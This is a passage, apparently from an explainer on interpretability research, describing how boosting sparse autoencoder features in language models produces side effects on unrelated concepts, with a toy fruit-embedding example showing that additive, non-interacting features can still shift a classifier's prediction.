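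The researchers then increased the feature most closely related to each concept and divided the effect on that concept by the sum of the effects on unrelated concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. Each sum included seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", so a single side effect could still be small.

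When they changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The features did not interact, yet each one still affected several concepts. The same is true in the slanted fruit example, where changing red to yellow always moves the embedding by (−2, −2), whatever the fruit, and changing apple to banana always moves it by (−2, 0). The two changes add up exactly, but changing the colour alone can still change the prediction from apple to banana if a classifier identifies the fruit from the first number.
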